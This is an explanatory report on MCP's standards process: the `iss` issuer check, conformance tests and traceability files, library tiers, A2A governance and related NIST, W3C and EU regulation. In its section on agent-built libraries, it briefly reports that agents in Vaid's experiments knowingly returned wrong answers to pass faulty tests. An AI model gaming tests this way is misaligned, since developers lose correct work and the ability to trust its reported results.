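The rule about the `iss` field, which names the login service that sent a response, began as a proposal of 25 March 2026. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) explains why MCP needed it. To stop an attacker from passing off one login service's response as another's, an OAuth client can either check `iss` or use a different return address for each login service. The second defence doesn't work when a client identifies itself by publishing a fixed file, as MCP recommends, because the file can't list every login service in advance.

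Lauber made the check a MUST for clients when the field is present, but made sending the field only a SHOULD for login services, because many don't send it yet. Lauber also departed from the internet standard that defines the field, which recommends discarding a response that contains `iss` if the login service hasn't announced that it sends the field. Services often start sending it before they update their announcement, so following the recommendation would block legitimate logins without making anyone safer.

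Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set out the current procedure:

1. A working group agrees to sponsor the proposal. If nobody sponsors it within 180 days, the maintainers close it, though the author can revive it later.
2. The author builds a prototype that reviewers can run. Pseudocode isn't enough, but the code doesn't have to be good enough for a product.
3. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments.
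4. The author writes the specification text and finishes the reference implementation. If the proposal changes observable behaviour, somebody also writes conformance tests, which the reference implementation has to pass.
5. The sponsor checks that everything is there and marks the proposal Final.

The prototype comes before the decision because it can reveal awkward cases that don't show up in a design document. This order is closer to "running code" than the IETF's own practice, but a proposal can still become Final before any official library supports it. Authors must also address security implications, even if there are none. The two-sentence security section in the heartbeat RFC would probably have met that requirement.

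Even after a library supports a rule, applications may not benefit. A client library can check `iss` only if the application passes it the value from the web address to which the login service returned the user. According to Model Context Protocol's notes on a change to the TypeScript library, Cloudflare's agent library would keep working as before but would get no protection until its developers passed the value on. Lauber's stricter reference code makes the login fail if the login service has announced that it sends `iss` but the value is missing. Some applications will then stop working until somebody fixes them, but the failure will alert their developers to the problem.

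The maintainers also changed the timetable. For the July 2026 release, library maintainers had ten weeks between the frozen text and publication. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announced a longer sequence for later releases:

| Time before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 months | Planning begins |
| 6 months | Core Maintainers begin reviewing proposals |
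| 2½ months | Every proposal in the release must be Final |
| 1½ months | Tier 1 libraries publish test versions |
| 1 month | Only critical security fixes and release-blocking defects can still change the text |

The next release is due on 30 March 2027, so its proposals must be Final by about mid-January. An ordinary safety rule that misses the deadline must wait for the release planned for 28 September, more than eight months later. A library's maintainers could add the same protection in the meantime, and by September many programs might depend on their version.

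### Why the text overrides the tests

SEP-2484, a proposal made two days after Lauber's, introduced the rule that a change to observable behaviour needs a test before it can become Final. The proposal gives two reasons for the rule. Reference code shows only "one valid interpretation" of the text, and tests had been arriving late or not at all, so a library could pass all of them and still lack major features.

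According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers decided against requiring tests before a proposal is accepted, because that would have wasted work on proposals they later rejected. The proposal's sponsor judges whether it has enough tests. The maintainers decided not to give this job to the people who maintain the tests, since nobody had chosen them to approve changes to the protocol.

The written specification overrides the tests so that whoever writes a test can't change the protocol by mistake. A developer who thinks a test is wrong has to cite the passage it contradicts. Once a test maintainer marks the test as disputed, it no longer counts towards a library's score. If the two sides can't agree on what the passage means, either can ask the Core Maintainers to decide. This process works only if somebody reads the specification closely enough to notice that a test contradicts it.

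The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) gives another reason for tests. Without them, a standard can gradually become whatever its largest implementation does, and smaller projects have to imitate that implementation's mistakes. This happened with TLS, when client developers had to reorder their messages to suit faulty servers.

### Nine requirements for one login check

SEP-2484 also requires a traceability file for each proposal it covers. The file lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal and gives either the name of a test or a reason for not having one. For `iss`, the file has nine entries, of which these are four:

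| Requirement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clients must reject a login service's description of itself if it names a different service | Test |
| Clients must compare the two names exactly, without tidying them first | Test |
| Login services should send `iss` | No test yet, because the test program can't complete a login with a real service |
| After a mismatch, clients must not act on or display the error message | No test, because other programs can't see what a client displays |

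*feat(sep-2468): cover the remaining untested traceability rows* (pcarleton, 2026) describes the first two tests. In the first, the test program runs a fake login service whose description names `attacker.example.com` and gives login addresses that appear nowhere else. If the client sends a request to one of those addresses, it must have trusted a description it should have rejected.

The second test adds a slash to the end of the login service's name. Many programs treat `https://login.example` and `https://login.example/` as the same address, and JavaScript's standard tool for handling addresses adds the slash automatically. A client that uses this tool before comparing the names will wrongly accept the response. To check the test, Carleton wrote a client with this mistake. It passed all 14 checks in an existing `iss` test and failed the new one. Sun and colleagues found similar gaps in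 the official suite when they audited the Python and TypeScript libraries. This example suggests that somebody has to think of each mistake before a test can catch it.

Carleton added the two tests on 22 May 2026, one day after the maintainers froze the July specification. Until then, four of the nine requirements had neither a working test nor an accepted reason for lacking one.

### Duties that no test covers

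mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, from an independent MCP library, reproduces the project's traceability entries for 12 proposals as they stood in June 2026. In total they contain 159 requirements. The suite tested 79 of these, two were waiting for tests, and the maintainers had excluded the other 78.

Some of the exclusions don't matter. Eighteen concern rules that a later proposal had made unnecessary or moved out of the core protocol. Others reflect unfinished tools. The suite couldn't yet test clients that run local servers, for example, and the maintainers can fix that. But many of the rest are security duties that another program can't observe:

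- Clients must keep long-lived login tokens confidential when they store them.
- A cache must not give one user's results to another.
- Servers must apply suitable access controls to each tool and resource.
- Servers must treat `requestState` as if an attacker controlled it.

The last of these comes from the procedure for asking the user a question during a tool call. A server that needs to ask "Delete 3 files?" can put its unfinished work into a piece of text called `requestState`. The client sends this text back with the user's answer, so any copy of the server can finish the job. But a malicious client could first add another file to the list, and a server that didn't check the text for changes might delete a file that the user had no right to delete.

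The specification tells servers to protect the text against changes, for example with a cryptographic signature. However, the sample in the release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is plain Base64, the reversible encoding that some freelancers in the password experiments mistook for protection. It decodes to a step number and a list of files called a, b and c, with no signature. The sample was only meant to show the format, but developers copy samples and could leave out the signature as a result.

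An excluded duty can still be tested indirectly. For example, the suite's `sep-2322-reject-tampered-state` check covers the most important consequence of failing to protect the text. Similarly, no test can check whether a client stores each login service's credentials separately, but one can check whether the client sends them to the wrong service. No indirect test is possible for a password file that never leaves the client's computer.

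SEP-2484 exempts some proposals, including those that only recommend ways to make an implementation more secure. This could give authors a small incentive to write a safety rule as advice, because a MUST requires either a test or a written explanation of why there isn't one.

The maintainers seem aware that exclusions are easy to abuse. SEP-2484 tells sponsors to be suspicious if most of a proposal's requirements have no test. Model Context Protocol's *new-sep* reproduces the project's instructions to AI agents for drafting traceability files. An agent may propose a test by itself, but a person has to approve every exclusion.

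### What a library's tier reveals

Developers can use the tiers, which are based on test results, to choose a library. In late August 2026, Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* listed ten official libraries, with TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust in Tier 1, Java and Ruby in Tier 2, and Swift, PHP and Kotlin in Tier 3. A library can lose its Tier 1 place if any existing test fails continuously for four weeks. The SDK Working Group makes that decision, and Model Context Protocol lists the libraries' own maintainers as the group's members. The maintainers therefore judge their own libraries and one another's, but each library's results must be published, which makes favouritism harder.

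When the project audited the PHP library in August, nearly all the failures concerned logins, according to Model Context Protocol:

| Tests | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Client, login and authorisation | 1 | 39 |
| Client, everything else | 9 | 11 |
| Server | 67 | 67 |

The PHP maintainers had listed every failed login test in advance as work still to do. A failure may also mean only that the client can't log in, which is inconvenient but safe. The gap becomes dangerous if developers fill it with their own login code and omit the same checks. In November the library, Model Context Protocol's *mcp/sdk*, was still labeled experimental on its page.

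The perfect server score doesn't show that a server checks the tokens clients send. The PHP library has code for this, as Model Context Protocol explains, but in June the official suite didn't yet test these checks. A server might therefore get full marks even if it accepted a token issued for a different server, which the June 2025 revision was meant to prevent.

Every test also counts equally, so a library could fail ten of the login tests among these 50 client tests and still reach the 80 per cent required for Tier 2. A separate minimum for security tests would prevent this.

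Anyone can run the suite. Logiscape, which maintains an unofficial PHP library, reports that the library passes every applicable required test. A developer who picked the official library by default would therefore have got much weaker login support, and the published scores are the easiest way to find that out.

The scores still cover libraries, not the finished products that users depend on. In September 2026 Carleton (2026) introduced a hosted version of the tests that companies can run against their deployed clients and servers. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, planned to test whether MCP's login features work between independent products and to present the results at a Gartner conference. The foundation explained that companies want to combine clients and servers of their choice without losing security. Both schemes are voluntary, so owners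 who have forgotten about a server are unlikely to take part.

### A2A's rules and the Agentic AI Foundation

A2A's developers tried to reduce the gap between text and code by making part of the specification machine-readable. The authoritative definition of A2A's messages is a Protocol Buffers file, a formal list of each message's fields and their types, which software can turn into code for many programming languages. According to the A2A specification, this reduces drift. It should prevent some of the mistakes people make when they translate a specification by hand, such as the MCP Python library's loss of its limits on numbers. But a list of fields can't express a rule such as "an agent must not pass on more rights than it has", so A2A's editors still have to write such rules in English.

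The change was disruptive for existing users. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that it affects every program that reads A2A messages. For example, the task status `working` is now `TASK_STATE_WORKING`.

A2A's test kit, the TCK, has separate levels for products that meet the mandatory requirements, those that also follow the recommendations, and those that implement everything. MCP's suite only warns when a product breaks a recommendation. A company that follows A2A's recommendations can advertise the middle level, though only customers who care about the label will reward it.

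The two projects also give power to different people. Under its charter, A2A's technical steering committee oversees all technical work, and each founding organisation could appoint a member (Lossless Group lists Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research). MCP gives its maintainer roles to individuals, reserves no seats for companies, and lets its lead maintainers veto decisions. In the economists' models, a committee of rivals is prone to delay, and giving someone the power to break deadlocks can help. MCP should therefore reach decisions faster, while A2A's arrangement should make it harder for one company to impose its own design. Nobody seems to have compared how the two projects handled a similar safety rule.

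The Agentic AI Foundation has owned MCP since December 2025. Its founding projects also included Block's agent goose and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, but each project makes its own technical decisions, including whether a safety rule should be a MUST. The foundation mainly assures competitors that Anthropic can't take MCP back or change its licence.

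Neutral ownership doesn't spread the work evenly. Carleton works for Anthropic, leads the login code in the TypeScript and Python libraries, sponsored Lauber's proposal, and wrote and merged the two tests described above. Someone who knows the subject that well is likely to write good tests. But SEP-2484 relies partly on different people reading the same sentence and disagreeing about what it means, and that can't happen if one person does most of the reading.

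### Libraries that AI agents build from tests

Carleton lists faster code generation for new implementations among the benefits of conformance tests. This benefit matters much more now that AI coding agents can run thousands of tests, read the failures and keep changing their code until every test passes.

Programmers demonstrated this with HTML parsers, which turn the text of a web page into the structure that a browser displays. Developers share a collection of more than 9,000 parser tests called html5lib-tests. In December 2025 Emil Stenström released JustHTML, a Python parser that passes these tests and was written largely by coding agents. The programmer Simon Willison then had OpenAI's Codex agent port it to JavaScript. The agent worked for about four and a half hours with very little supervision and produced roughly 9,000 lines of code that passed the tests. Other people soon made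 versions in Swift and OCaml.

Willison's agent could read the Python code as well as run the tests, so these projects don't show that tests can replace a reference implementation. HTML is also unusually well suited to testing because its specification defines what a parser should do with almost any malformed page, which means the tests can cover mistakes as thoroughly as correct input.

MCP's suite is much less complete. An agent working only from the tests could build a client that checks `iss` correctly but stores login tokens where any program can read them, and no test would fail. The agent would also need the written specification, and the traceability files could show it which duties have no test. Faulty tests are another danger. Many of the agents in Vaid's experiments knowingly returned a wrong answer to pass one, whereas a human maintainer might dispute the test.

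If generating a library becomes easy enough, fewer developers will need the official ones. Influence over what they build would then shift from the official libraries' defaults to the tests and the specification's text. A shared mistake would also be harder to fix, because a new release of an official library wouldn't reach programs that use a generated one instead. MCP's maintainers report that many people point their agents at the official libraries, so those defaults remain important for now.

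### NIST, the IETF and the W3C

Public bodies and older standards organisations have also started work on agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity, so NIST hasn't chosen between written specifications and code.

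NIST began mostly by asking questions. It asked the public how attackers can exploit agents and how developers can secure them, and it planned meetings about what prevents companies in particular industries from using agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence also proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, with MCP and OAuth among the candidate standards. The center usually builds a working example from commercial products and publishes a guide to it. If it does so here, NIST will have produced something close to a reference implementation for agent logins. NIST would then need a plan for maintaining the example, and a better one than Anthropic had for its Postgres server.

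NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI agents. Private companies can ignore the catalogue, but federal agencies have to use it and can pass its requirements on to their suppliers. The catalogue can therefore affect products without a general law or a test suite.

Some of the most relevant work at the IETF extends existing standards. MCP's recommended way for clients to identify themselves, an important part of its login rules, depends on an OAuth working group draft that the IETF can still change. Another working group is developing a way for bots to prove to a website who operates them. Anyone can submit a draft about agents, as Syed did with the one that overlooked MCP's security requirements, but a draft has no official standing until the IETF adopts it.

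The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts WebMCP, a proposal that would let a web page offer its functions as tools to an agent in the user's browser. A shopping site, for instance, could offer a search tool so that the agent wouldn't have to find and click the right buttons. Engineers from Google and Microsoft wrote much of the text, and Chrome began offering an early version to developers in 2026. A W3C community group is responsible for WebMCP, and such groups can publish reports but not W3C standards. A browser maker may therefore settle some of the safety rules in code before an official standard exists, as happened with the same-origin policy and SameSite cookies. A browser already separates sites from one another and can ask the user for permission, so it is better placed to enforce those rules than most MCP hosts.

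### Why European law needs a written standard

The European Union's AI Act gives written standards a legal role that a software library cannot have. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. They must, for instance, keep logs automatically and allow people to oversee them effectively. Harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and recognised European standards bodies write, fill in the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

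A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its own solution is good enough. Using a well-designed library might help, but it doesn't create the presumption. EU law defines a standard as a type of document, and only three organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, can adopt a European one. MCP's specification doesn't qualify either, unless one of those organisations adopts its content.

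The EU's highest court held in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public was entitled to see the toy safety standards that campaigners had requested. Courts and regulators need a fixed text that they can interpret and that companies could have read beforehand, so a library whose behaviour changes with every release would be a poor substitute.

Written law can also cover some norms that conformance tests can't check. A regulator can, for example, demand a product's documentation and logs and examine how its approval prompt works. The Act's rules on oversight and logging cover much the same practices as two of MCP's weakest recommendations. But these rules apply only to high-risk systems, which excludes an ordinary chat app connected to a weather server. Most companies that make high-risk systems will assess their own compliance.

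The drawback is delay. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. MCP's maintainers published four revisions of their authorisation rules between March 2025 and July 2026. A European standard detailing any of the first three would have been out of date by the time companies had to follow it, so the standards will probably have to state what a system must achieve and leave the protocol's details to others.

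The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires software products sold in the EU to be secure by default. Manufacturers must also check the open-source components they include, while foundations that maintain open-source software have lighter duties. A company that sells an MCP client will therefore be responsible for an unsafe default even if it came from an official library, so the company has a reason to change the setting or press the maintainers to change it for everyone.
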